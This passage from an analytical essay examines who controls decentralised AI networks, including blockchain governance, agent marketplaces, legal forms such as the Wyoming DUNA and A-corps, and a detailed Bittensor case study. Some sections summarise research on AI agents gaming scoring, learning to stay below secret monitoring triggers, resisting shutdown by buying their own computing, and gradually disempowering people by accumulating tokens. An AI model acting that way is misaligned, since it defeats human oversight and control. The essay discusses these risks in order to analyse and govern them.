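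Developers can't make anyone install their software, as Ethereum Classic demonstrates, so these episodes are evidence of strong influence, not complete control. The difference is small in an emergency, because operators have little time to check the developers' work and the alternative is software they know is broken. At other times operators can refuse more easily, and the developers' power depends on how often they do.

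### How the word "decentralised" protects insiders

In June 2018 William Hinman, a director at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said that current sales of Ethereum's currency were not sales of securities. Securities law requires disclosure partly because investors depend on the work of identifiable people. Hinman thought Ethereum had become decentralised enough that buyers did not depend on a central group in this way.

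Walch thinks he confused two meanings of "decentralised". It can mean that many computers hold copies of a record, so the record survives if some fail, or that no small group has power. Officials notice the thousands of computers, which are easy to count, but overlook the few people who decide what those computers run, because a developer's influence is hard to measure.

This mistake protects insiders, and Walch calls the result a "Veil of Decentralization". If nobody in particular runs the network, there is nobody to hold responsible for what it does. Company law also shields people from liability, but in return directors owe duties to the company, and an injured person can sue the company itself. The developers and miners of a "decentralised" network may get the protection without owing those duties or creating a legal entity that anyone could sue.

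The BIS article uses economics to examine the same problem in decentralised finance, or DeFi, which means lending, trading and investment services that run on smart contracts instead of through banks. Economists have long argued that no contract can cover every future event, which is one reason companies have managers. The BIS says that code has the same limitation, which it calls "algorithm incompleteness". Somebody has to decide how to respond to events the programmers didn't foresee, so the BIS considers full decentralisation an illusion.

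An AI network is an especially good example because its developers can't list in advance every way contributors might game the scoring. But the argument only proves that a network needs some way of making decisions, and ten thousand equal members could make them by vote. To show that a few people will make them, the BIS relies on its other points, about fixed costs and insiders' tokens.

The BIS is also more hopeful than Walch. It reasons that if every platform has people who govern it, those governance structures give regulators a natural place to start, and it compares holders of governance tokens to shareholders. Halaburda notes that the European Union already requires crypto service providers to disclose how they are governed and how tokens are distributed. This makes the fifth premise the weakest. The first four imply that a few people are in charge, and a court may be able to give those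 people orders if it can find them. Walch's complaint was largely that officials hadn't looked. The fifth premise is stronger for a network whose leaders are anonymous or can no longer change the software.

### When AI systems hold the tokens

Critics so far have worried that rich or well-placed people will rule the network. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose power to AI systems, even without a sudden takeover.

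Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work and consent. If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and strikes, votes and consumer choices lose force. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.

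They also distinguish between two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might grow richer but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues wrote about whole societies, but they mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, which could happen in a token network. An agent could earn tokens by answering questions, pay for its own computing and stake the rest. If the founder in the earlier example were instead a group of agents with 20% of the tokens, they would have most of the stake after 10 rounds, even if none of them wanted control. People would stake only half their tokens because they had rent to pay, while the agents would stake everything because they had no instructions to do otherwise.

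The example leaves out the agents' computing bills, which might be as large as a person's rent. If an agent's developer can withdraw its tokens, the developer gains the votes, and the network has an ordinary problem of concentrated ownership. Power passes to the AI system only if nobody can take the tokens back. The tokens would also lose their value if people stopped buying them, unless AI systems traded mostly with one another. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy like that as a possible future, but they do not measure a trend towards it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their account and similar ones for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption.

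One of their proposals is to restrict which assets AI systems can own. They expect this to be only a stopgap, because people will try harder to get around a restriction the more money it costs them. The restriction would also be difficult to apply in a token network, because a network that can't detect whether two wallets belong to the same person probably can't detect whether a wallet belongs to a person at all.

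### Vote caps, identity checks and other remedies

Supporters can reply that votes don't have to follow tokens so closely. The simplest reform is a cap on each holder's votes. With a cap of 5%, a founder with 40% of the tokens would have 5% of the votes. But if the cap applies to wallets, the founder can split the tokens evenly among eight wallets and still vote with the full 40%.

Quadratic voting gives each member votes equal to the square root of their tokens, so each extra vote takes more tokens than the last. Someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes, and someone with 100 tokens has 10, which reduces the large holder's advantage from 100 to 1 to 10 to 1. Halaburda notes that this works only if each person has a single account. Otherwise the large holder can put one token in each of 10,000 wallets and cast 10,000 votes. If the small holder doesn't also split their tokens, the large holder's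 advantage is 1,000 to 1, ten times what it is under ordinary token voting. A network that can't identify its members may therefore be safer without quadratic voting.

Identity checks would repair both rules and supply the Sybil cost that Kwon and colleagues found missing. A network could require members to show a passport or have their eyes scanned before voting. Whoever runs the checks could then exclude people or admit false identities for friends, and a government could pressure that party as it did Anthropic. Some members might also sell their votes after passing the check. These problems may still be less serious than letting one holder pose as thousands.

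AI agents complicate the matter because one person can run many of them. In *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, Chaffer (2025) suggests giving each agent a permanent identity that its owner can't sell. The network would limit how much any one agent could stake for votes, give more say to agents with a good record and reduce the influence of those that stopped contributing. Panels of people and highly rated agents would check the results. Chaffer describes the scheme as purely theoretical. A limit per agent doesn't restrain an owner who can easily copy agents, unless the network also links each agent to its owner. The panels would become powerful too, because they would decide whose work counted as useful.

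Supporters also point out that a public blockchain shows outsiders every payment and recorded vote, which is more than they can see inside a private AI company. But it doesn't show owners' names, private agreements or conversations. In autumn 2018, for example, Ethereum's leading developers held an invitation-only meeting in Prague without their usual live broadcast, and the blockchain didn't show what they said. Some participants defended the meeting because it let developers discuss risks frankly.

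Halaburda wants exchanges to list a network's tokens only after the network publishes reports on token ownership and voting. Most networks want a listing, so many would probably comply. But the reports would be only as accurate as the network's knowledge of who owned each wallet, and someone outside the network would need the power to check them.

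## The case that the outcome depends on rules and on ties to outside law

A third group of writers wants networks to have that kind of outside check. They share the supporters' fear that one company or government could take over an important AI system, and the critics' fear that anonymous insiders could run a network. They think a network can avoid both dangers only if its rules stop any one party from controlling it and the law can reach the people behind it.

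Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) argued in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* that a DAO could give many people binding votes on AI projects and leave a public record for auditors. But they warned that an AI system running a DAO without any people in it could buy its own computing power and would be hard to shut down. They also noted that if a DAO discovered a dangerous technique and its members had to vote on whether to develop it, every voter would have to know about it and could leak it.

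The third position depends on separating the power to decide how a system works from the power to make someone pay for the harm it does. Suppose an agent on a network cheats a pensioner out of $10,000. If nobody knows who owns the agent, the pensioner gets nothing, and the other members may not mind because the fraud brings in fees. If one company runs the whole network, the pensioner can sue it, but a government can also order that company to cut off its users, as happened to Anthropic. If thousands of members set the rules but every agent has a named owner, a court can make the owner repay the $10,000 without gaining any say over the other agents.

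In practice, this means linking every agent to an owner, keeping records that nobody can alter and requiring deposits that the network can confiscate. Someone must also be able to halt a dangerous agent, and no member should be able to gain too much power. The main difficulty is that whoever keeps the list of owners and decides when to halt an agent could become the central authority that the network was supposed to avoid.

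### Markets with borders

The most detailed version of this case is *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. For example, two people's assistants might want the same holiday accommodation. The first gives way because its user has more important requests, and the second pays it in a currency made for agents, which the first can spend on those requests.

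"Virtual Agent Economies" calls a sandbox economy permeable if events inside it can easily affect the ordinary economy, and vice versa. It predicts that a large, permeable one will develop by accident unless people plan something else. As a warning, it cites the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers mostly blame on automated trading. Agents also act too fast for people to step in, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. A separate currency could slow the spread of a crisis, but agents would still need to exchange it for ordinary money. No single company can create this separation, because agents could trade through its competitors.

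A later paper by the same group, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do. It argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. One agent could collect company filings, another could extract the figures and a third could analyse them, together producing a report that none could have written alone. A developer who tested each agent separately could miss what the agents can do together.

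Their plan has four layers of defence: the rules of the market, safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. The layers add protection only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

The market rules do the most to make someone answerable. Before an agent can enter, its owner has to prove their legal identity, and a central directory links that identity to the agent's cryptographic ID. Agents created by other agents need the same link. To take a high-risk job, an agent also has to pay a deposit. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. Automatic "circuit breakers" can slow a few agents or pause almost the whole market in response to warning signs such as a burst of transactions or one group hoarding computing power.

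This would give the pensioner someone to sue. It would also provide the identity checks that vote caps and quadratic voting need.

But whoever runs the directory decides who can enter the market. Tomašev and colleagues admit that their plan needs some central enforcement and that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture it. Whoever did so could disable the safeguards or use them against a rival, for example by freezing its deposits. They recommend several independent oversight bodies but leave open how to keep those bodies honest.

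They would also keep the exact triggers for intervention secret, because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them. Secrecy makes sense for catching cheats, but it would keep members from checking whether the overseers treated everyone equally.

Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for. Buyers have good reason to pay if an unsafe agent could lose them money, but less if it mostly harms strangers.

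### Agents write the rules and people judge

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) try to avoid a single enforcer by dividing its powers. Agents write rules, software carries them out, and people judge disputes. An earlier working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), describes how a similar division could grow from individual companies to an economy of agents across the internet.

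In AgentCity, an agent proposes how to divide up a job, with a budget, deadlines and quality standards. The proposal needs five sponsors. The agents debate the options for up to three rounds and then rank them all. The option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins, as long as at least 60% of agents vote. Software then checks the winning plan against a constitution that only people can change, and turns it into a smart contract if it passes.

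Agents bid for the work, and by default the software weights quality at 60% and price at 40%. The winning agent has to file a tamper-evident record of what it did before anyone evaluates the result. If the agent behaves unusually, the software freezes the job and a panel of at least five people reviews the evidence. The panel can lift the freeze, impose penalties or amend the constitution. The agent's human owner bears any penalty and can lose part or all of a deposit.

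For the deposit to deter cheating, the expected penalty has to be larger than the gain:

$$P \times s \times k > g$$

Here $P$ is the chance of catching the agent, $s$ is the deposit, $k$ is the share of it that the network confiscates, and $g$ is the profit from cheating. Suppose an agent could gain $1,000 by cheating and the network confiscates the whole deposit. If it catches half of all cheats, the deposit must exceed $2,000. If it catches one in ten, the deposit must exceed $10,000. A network that is bad at catching cheats therefore needs deposits that many small contributors can't afford.

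Each agent has one vote regardless of its stake, but an owner can get more votes by registering more agents and paying more deposits. AgentCity records who owns each agent, so it could count votes by owner, but the proposed rule counts agents. AgentCity relies instead on software that looks for agents with suspiciously similar rankings. Detection will be difficult when there are few options, because many rankings will match by chance. Five options can be ranked in only 120 ways, so 200 agents voting independently and at random would produce about 166 pairs with identical rankings. Honest agents built on the same model would probably agree even more often.

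Ruan and Zhang pre-registered an experiment, which means they wrote down their predictions before running it. In the main part, 200 agents share a pool of resources for 200 rounds. About 60% are cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% hostile. The experiment compares four versions of the economy, with ten runs of each:

- No rules at all.
- Rules that appear only in the agents' instructions.
- Rules that smart contracts enforce.
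- The complete system, which adds financial incentives and human judges.

Halfway through the first experiment, the researchers add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 with good reputations and declare a finished project faulty. They predict that the complete system will finish more than 80% of its projects and that the version without rules will finish less than 40%. A second experiment compares those two versions with 50 to 1,000 agents.

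There are no results yet. In April 2026, Ruan and Zhang wrote that the experiments were in progress. They had run only a pilot with five agents, and they don't appear to have published anything since.

Good results would still be weak evidence about human judgment, because a program with fixed rules stands in for the judges. The complete system also adds the judges and the financial incentives at the same time, so the experiment can't measure how much the judges contribute. Ruan and Zhang concede that nothing would protect the system if most agents were hostile and someone had also compromised the judges. They also expect monthly income of $51,000 and spending of $98,700 under the default settings, so people would have to change the settings to keep the system solvent.

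### Building rules into the protocol

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) doubt that naming an owner is enough, because the owner may be unable to stop the agent. They would put rules into the protocol itself, so that forbidden actions fail. They compare this to a barrier down the middle of a road, which works even if a driver has never read the traffic laws. A protocol could, for instance, withhold computing power from any agent without a verifiable ID.

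Two draft standards for Ethereum show how this might work. ERC-8004 sets up public registries of agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work. ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. Neither requires identifying an agent's owner, so they could work even when owners hide. But the pensioner would still have nobody to sue, and the standards govern only the agents that use them.

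Allen and colleagues add that entries in a public registry can still be false. An agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm, and a newcomer with no record may lose work to established agents. They observe that people often fix such problems by appointing trusted authorities, which defeats the purpose of a system meant to work without them.

Hu and Rong recognise that people who write a protocol's rules would have a great deal of power. They set four conditions:

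- **Legitimacy:** the people who write the rules need rightful authority to do so.
- **Contestability:** people must be able to challenge and change the rules, for example through upgrades, forks or rules that expire.
- **Transparency:** the network must explain its rules and the choices behind them in language people can understand, as well as publishing the code.
- **Non-domination:** designers, rich token holders and computer operators must not be able to use the rules to exercise arbitrary power over others.

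These conditions are hard to meet together. If members can easily change a rule, so can someone who gains a majority, but if nobody can change it, nobody can correct mistakes in it. The secret triggers that Tomašev and colleagues recommend would make the rules less transparent.

Non-domination would also require limits on AI voters. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) proposes capping AI agents' share of a DAO's voting power, but reports that no current DAO has such a cap. To enforce a cap, a DAO would have to know which wallets belong to agents.

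Legitimacy is the hardest condition, because it isn't clear who could authorise the rules. A building code can require fire exits because a legislature gave it that authority. Hu and Rong think decentralised AI breaks this link between rules and a legislature, and they know of no proposal that fully restores it. Token holders could vote, but people without tokens would have no say even if the network harmed them. Developers and hardware makers have the practical power to impose rules, but nobody elected them. A legislature has a better claim to represent the public, but only in its own country, and supporters of these networks don't want a government to have that much control.

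As a compromise, legislatures could require every agent to have a traceable owner and let members decide matters such as pay and scoring. This would give each group authority over the decisions that most affect it, but a government could always demand more later. Hu and Rong note that the companies and developers who build the underlying technology are relatively few and easy to identify. This makes them easier to regulate, but also easier to pressure improperly. Agents could also move to a blockchain with looser rules.

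### Giving courts someone to address

A more familiar solution is to make the network a legal entity under ordinary law. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) lets a group of at least 100 members form an association that can own property, sue and be sued. Its smart contracts can count as part of its governing rules. The association can make a profit but can't pay dividends. It can pay reasonable amounts for services, including taking part in votes.

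Someone who wants to sue the association can deliver the court papers to its appointed agent or an administrator, or to any member if neither is available. A court can also dissolve the association. Members aren't liable just because they are members, so a claimant could win the case but collect little if the association has little money.

The act does much more for accountability than for dispersing power. Companies can be members, and by default votes follow each member's voting rights. An association could consist of one member with 51% of the votes and 99 members who share the rest. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) later changed how these associations convert to ordinary nonprofit associations and what happens to their assets when they close.

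The legal form may also leave the public unsure who is in charge. The P2P Foundation's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* page quotes the investment firm a16z crypto, which listed protecting members' privacy from the federal government as one of the law's benefits. A court could then give the association orders without the public learning who controlled it, which was one of the critics' main complaints.

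Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a legal form for the agents themselves. An AI agent can copy itself, merge with others or disappear, so a court may struggle to tell which agent did something. They think the law needs a "thin" identity, which links each action to a person, and a "thick" identity, which distinguishes one agent from another.

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. People would own it and AI systems would operate it, but it would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. If a thousand copies of an agent traded through one A-corp and one of them cheated a customer, the customer could sue the A-corp without working out which copy was responsible. They expect A-corps to respond to the threat of liability much as a rational company would.

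Hu and Rong object that owners may be liable for something they can't stop. If the agents use a freely available model and run on computers around the world that the owners don't control, fining the owners won't shut the agents down. Hu and Rong compare the owners to a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control.

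One reply is that liability can influence an owner's decisions before the agent is launched. Suppose an agent would earn its owner $50,000 but has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage. If the owner had to pay for all the damage, the expected cost would be $100,000, so the owner would have reason to build in a reliable off switch or not launch the agent. But if a claimant could collect only from the A-corp, and the A-corp had $20,000, the expected cost would be $2,000. The proposal therefore needs large deposits or compulsory insurance to work well. Tomašev and colleagues also favour insurance, partly because insurers could refuse to cover agents without proper controls. None of this would help with an agent whose creator never registered it.

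### What blockchains do for agents so far

In their 2026 survey, Allen and colleagues found that decentralised technology had so far mainly handled payments between agents. It doesn't by itself strengthen the training and filters that developers use to make agents behave well. Allen and colleagues see an opportunity to use it for spending caps, limits on the number of transactions and automatic suspension of agents that behave oddly. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* points to a similar gap. Agents can already pay, but the other side of a deal still needs to know who authorised an agent, what limits it had and whether it delivered the service.

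Proving that an agent is safe is harder than proving that it has paid. Special hardware can show that an agent is running particular code, but this doesn't help others judge its safety much if the developer keeps the code secret. Allen and colleagues discuss having a language model read the code inside the sealed hardware and publish a safety score. Nobody yet knows how reliably the model would detect code written to deceive it.

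Payments already give the law some hold over agents. Most new agent payment systems use stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar. Two issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so to enforce sanctions. A government can therefore cut off an agent's money even if it can't find the owner or switch the agent off, but it relies on a few companies to do this. A network that paid agents only in its own token could avoid that control until the agents needed ordinary money.

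## Who controls the networks that exist

Bittensor is the best available test of these three positions. It was the largest decentralised AI project by market value in 2025, and its blockchain holds years of public records of stakes and payments. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, its main token, TAO, had a market value of about $3.4 billion in March 2026, and the tokens of its 128 sub-networks, or subnets, were worth another $1.4 billion. Stake and token prices largely determine who earns money on Bittensor, but they have had little to do with who can change its software.

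### How Bittensor divides its rewards

Anyone who pays to register a subnet becomes its owner, chooses its task and writes the rules for testing the work. A subnet can have up to 256 participants, each either a miner or a validator. The standard split gives 41% of a subnet's new tokens to miners, 41% to validators and the people who stake with them, and 18% to the owner. Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* lists an October 2026 release that lets owners change this split once a week. Miners have no vote on the split, and owners can now take up to 33%, as long as miners get at least 33% and validators get no more than 50%.

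Bittensor has also changed how it divides new tokens between subnets. Lui and Sun explain that the 64 largest validators decided the division until February 2025. Since then it has depended on trading in the subnets' own tokens. Under the July 2026 rules (Arbos, *The V431 Upgrade*, 2026), a subnet's share follows the recent average price of its token, with a penalty for subnets that destroy their miners' pay. A second July release (Bittensor, *The V440 Upgrade*, 2026) sharply cuts the rewards of subnets whose token price falls below a threshold set around the 32nd rank. Someone with enough money can therefore raise a subnet's income by buying its token, or lower it by selling.

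Large validators regained some influence that same month. Nearly half of all TAO sits in a pool called root, and Bittensor's *Root Reborn* puts the income of root stakers at about 26% of all new tokens. The software used to convert that income into TAO as soon as it arrived. Now each staker's chosen validator decides which subnets' tokens to hold instead. A validator with many root stakers works rather like a fund manager, and can support the price of a subnet's tokens, and so the subnet's rewards, by holding them. A cap of one-sixteenth on any single holding limits how far one validator can favour one subnet.

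Within a subnet, the validators' scores determine pay. Suppose the same three validators, with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake, score two miners, X and Y.

| Validator | Stake | Score for X | Score for Y | Share of validators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.9, cut to 0.5 | 0.1 | 29.4% |
| B | 35% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 42.9% |
| C | 25% | 0.4 | 0.6, cut to 0.5 | 27.6% |

As before, the software cuts ("clips") any score above the level that half the stake supports. This stake-weighted median is 0.5 for both miners. After clipping, the totals are 0.475 for X and 0.34 for Y, so X earns 58% of the miners' tokens and Y earns 42%.

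Validators earn more if they backed the miners that the whole group ended up rewarding. The formula is

$$V_i=\sum_j B_{ij}M_j,\qquad B_{ij}=\frac{S_i\tilde W_{ij}}{\sum_k S_k\tilde W_{kj}}$$

Here $M_j$ is miner $j$'s share of the miners' tokens, $S_i$ is validator $i$'s stake, and $\tilde W_{ij}$ is the part of the validator's score that counts. $B_{ij}$ is the validator's "bond" to the miner, which works like a share in the miner's success. Validator A holds 42.1% of the bonds to X and 11.8% of the bonds to Y, so it earns 0.421 × 0.583 + 0.118 × 0.417 ≈ 29.4% of the validators' tokens. (The example assumes the strictest penalty for scores above the median, and scores that stay the same long enough for Bittensor's running averages to settle.)

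### Why copying other people's scores pays

Validator A has the most stake but earns much less than B, because A disagreed with the others. If A copied B's scores instead of using its own, its share would rise from 29.4% to 41.0%, and it would save the cost of testing the miners.

This would happen even if X really were far better than Y and A were the only validator who tested them carefully enough to notice. A would still gain by copying, and X's share of the miners' tokens would fall from 58% to 49%. The rule treats a validator who inflates a friend's score the same as one who has found something the others missed. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the official account of the scoring system, describes the system as rewarding stake-weighted agreement.

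Copying also gives more power to the validators whose scores others copy. If a validator with 30% of the stake tests the miners, and others with 25% copy its scores, those scores carry 55% of the stake and set the consensus alone, even if the validators never agreed to coordinate.

Bittensor's main defence is to encrypt scores until a set time, so that a copier sees only old ones. This works best where the right scores change quickly. If the same miners are good every week, last week's scores are nearly as useful as today's. Lui and Sun suggest discouraging copying by paying validators more for agreeing with the consensus, but this could easily encourage it, since a copier agrees with the consensus almost by definition.

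Bittensor's release list also includes an optional system called Null Consensus, which has no date yet. Under this system, the validator with the most stake would set miners' pay, and validators would earn in proportion to their stake. Validators would then gain no extra reward by copying each other, but only because a single validator's opinion would count.

### What two years of records show

Lui and Sun collected 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and they held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of the wallets could have formed a majority, which is enough to control the scores.

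Despite these figures, a typical subnet looked more like an oligarchy than a dictatorship. The median HHI was 0.089, about what eleven holders with equal shares would produce. Concentration was lower in subnets with more wallets and in older subnets, though it stopped falling with age after about six months, at an HHI near 0.08.

Rewards were more evenly spread than stake, with the richest 1% of wallets receiving 24% of rewards in the median subnet. Lui and Sun also measured the correlation of rewards with stake and with performance, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For validators, the correlation was mostly between 0.80 and 0.95 for stake and about 0.5 for performance. For miners, it was 0.50 to 0.80 for stake and 0.10 to 0.30 for performance.

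Lui and Sun conclude from this that stake drives earnings. That is convincing for validators, whose stake is part of the formula for their pay. The formula for miners' pay doesn't include their own stake, so some of the correlation may exist because successful miners earn more tokens and then stake them. "Performance" is also a weak measure here. For a miner it is a trust score based on validators' opinions, and for a validator it is agreement with the other validators. Nobody independently tested whether the best AI models earned the most.

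There are several other reasons to be careful with these numbers:

- Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, which has something to gain if Bittensor looks bad.
- They count miners and validators together. Miners don't need much stake to do their job, so including them makes the distribution look more unequal. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet, which is still a lot.
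- A validator's stake includes tokens that other people delegated. The records measure who controls the stake better than who owns it.
- Some subnets in the data have more than 10,000 wallets, although a subnet now has room for only 256 participants at once. Most of those wallets had presumably left, which makes "1% of wallets" hard to translate into a number of people.

The daily snapshots help with the last problem. Lui and Sun found that about 1–2% of wallets were still enough for a majority of the stake in the median subnet, or three to five wallets in a full subnet of 256. They propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet at that of the 88th-percentile wallet, which would have raised the figure to around 20%. But they tested the cap on past records, when nobody had a reason to get around it. A large holder could do so by splitting the stake among several wallets.

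The data also stop the day before Bittensor's redesign of February 2025, which ended the 64 largest validators' control over how rewards were divided. Lui and Sun expected the redesign to affect concentration and called for a new study, but nobody seems to have published a comparable one.

### Covenant AI's departure

On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, where it ran three subnets and had trained a language model called Covenant-72B. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare said that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, controlled the three people who approve changes to the software, and that Steeves made changes whenever he liked.

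Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant. He said Steeves had suspended rewards to the company's subnets, removed its power to moderate its own discussion channels, deprecated its infrastructure, and timed large token sales to put pressure on it.

The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves answered the next day, denying that he could suspend anyone's rewards. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because they weren't running and were destroying nearly all of their miners' pay. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He said he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts in his channel because Dare was removing honest criticism, but had kept him as a moderator. He said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure meant.

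Steeves accepts that he sold the tokens, that the sales affected the subnets' rewards, and that he interfered with Dare's control of the channel. He and Dare disagree about how much he sold, why he sold it, and whether he used any special power. Steeves said he had no privileges that ordinary TAO holders lack. That may be true of the sales, since anyone can sell, but an ordinary holder couldn't have stopped Dare from deleting posts. Where trading affects rewards, a founder with large holdings can also hurt a subnet by selling, without any special power.

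Steeves did not respond to the claim that he controlled software upgrades. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports that a website called Tao Papers appeared on the day Covenant left and made a more specific version of the claim. The site alleged that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two signers approved them within minutes. This remains an allegation, though much of it could be checked against the blockchain.

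Two months earlier, Steeves had stepped down as chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor. In TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation*, he said not much would change. He would join the same calls and keep writing code for the blockchain, but without the same legal authority. This arrangement resembles the informal leadership that Jo Freeman described.

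Covenant's exit cost the remaining participants money. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours and later traded around $262. By that evening Steeves had announced a reform, but it addressed subnet ownership, not control over upgrades.

### Three keys and no vote

According to *Governance*, part of Bittensor's own documentation, the network had no on-chain voting in mid-2026. Software changes and other privileged actions went through "sudo", a form of access that overrides the normal rules. Three Opentensor Foundation keys controlled sudo, and the keyholders are known as the Triumvirate. A "senate" of large validators used to vote on proposals, but Bittensor had removed it. A preview copy of Bittensor's developer documentation calls the three-key model "centralized" and says it was useful for getting the network started.

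This means Dare was right about the structure, whoever is in charge of it. If the keyholders agree on a change, no miner, validator or token holder can vote it down. None of this proves that Steeves controls the other keyholders.

Operators on Bittensor have less chance to refuse an upgrade than operators on Bitcoin. Bittensor's July upgrade took effect on the blockchain itself, and Arbos told operators that they didn't need to install anything. Those who disliked the upgrade would have had to fork the network. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* reports that the foundation had earlier planned to share the running of the blockchain's own computers with other organisations, which suggests that few others were running them at the time.

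Under one newer safeguard, another July upgrade needed approval from both the Triumvirate and an automated system that builds the software, according to the notice reproduced in NewReleases' *github RaoFoundation/subtensor v439*. Anyone can build the published code and compare the result with the version awaiting signatures. This makes it harder for a keyholder to secretly alter the software, but the automated system doesn't check whether a change is fair.

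Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes a replacement with two stages. Only a selected group of up to 20 proposers could put forward changes. The Triumvirate would have seven days to consider each proposal, and two of its three members would have to approve. The proposal would then go to at most 32 reviewers: the 16 largest eligible stakers and the 16 subnet owners with the highest-priced subnets. Both groups would change every 60 days, and someone who qualified for both would get only one vote.

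The reviewers would have between one and two days to approve or object to a proposed change. If at least 75% approved, the change would take effect immediately, and if at least 51% objected, the network would cancel it. Otherwise it would take effect when the time ran out. If a different person held each of the 32 seats, 17 would have to object to cancel the change. If 16 objected and the other 16 did not respond, it would still go ahead.

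This would be a real check on the Triumvirate, which has none now. But the reviewers could only block changes, not propose their own. Changes to the Triumvirate's membership would go through the same process, so two of its three members would have to approve replacing any of them. The reviewers' seats would also go to wallets, and one person can own several. Miners would have no seats unless they also qualified as owners or large stakers.

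The plan might also create the power that Steeves said he didn't have. In May 2026, he said proposers would be able to vote to switch off rewards to subnets that clearly abused the system, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Proposers could use this power to deal with cheats, but Covenant's subnets, which Steeves said weren't running, might well have been early candidates for losing their rewards.

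Steeves also said in May that the new system would arrive that summer. It hadn't by 3 August, when Bittensor last updated the plan. In early November, Bittensor's release list still showed no version introducing it, although the network had released more than ten other upgrades since the start of July. Even if the code arrives, the review stage will have no effect until the 32 seats are filled.

### Buying control of a subnet

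In July 2026, Bittensor introduced the reform that Steeves had announced on the evening of Covenant's exit. Someone who locks up enough of a subnet's tokens can now take over the subnet from its owner, along with the owner's share of rewards. Steeves presented this as protection for investors, who would see well in advance if an owner was preparing to sell and could move their support to another team. The reform helps investors when an owner leaves, as Covenant did, but it gives owners no protection from whoever controls upgrades.

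The mechanism depends on "conviction", a score that grows the longer tokens stay locked. Under the standard rates that Arbos gives, a challenger who permanently locks an amount $L$ has, after $t$ days, a conviction of

$$C(t)=L\left(1-e^{-t/43}\right)$$

This reaches about 63% of the locked amount after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. The current owner's tokens count in full immediately.

At first, a subnet at least a year old could change hands once total conviction reached 10% of its tokens, and the person with the most conviction would win. In August an accounting change accidentally made takeovers easier. Bittensor responded with a stricter rule, which its *Conviction Normalization* (2026) explains. A challenger's conviction on a single key must now exceed 18% of the eligible tokens, and must still exceed the owner's. Someone who locked 20% of the tokens would need about 99 days to pass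 the 18% threshold, and someone who locked exactly 18% would never pass it.

Bittensor estimated the cost of taking over each of the 88 subnets that were old enough:

| Rule | Median cost in TAO | Subnets costing under 1,000 TAO | Subnets where a challenger couldn't buy enough tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| July rule | 2,182 | 13 | 2 |
| After the accounting change | 1,765 | 23 | 1 |
| Current rule | 3,915 | 5 | 21 |

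The current median is roughly $740,000 at July's price of about $188 per TAO. The estimates also assume that the owner does nothing, but an owner can watch the challenge develop on the blockchain for weeks and then lock a few more tokens at the last moment. In August, the owner had the most conviction on each of the 88 subnets.

If takeovers were easy, a rich outsider could buy a well-run subnet just to collect the rewards. The current rule mostly threatens owners who have stopped paying attention. But Bittensor changed the conditions for losing a subnet twice in August alone, and subnet owners had no vote on either change.

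### How other token networks compare

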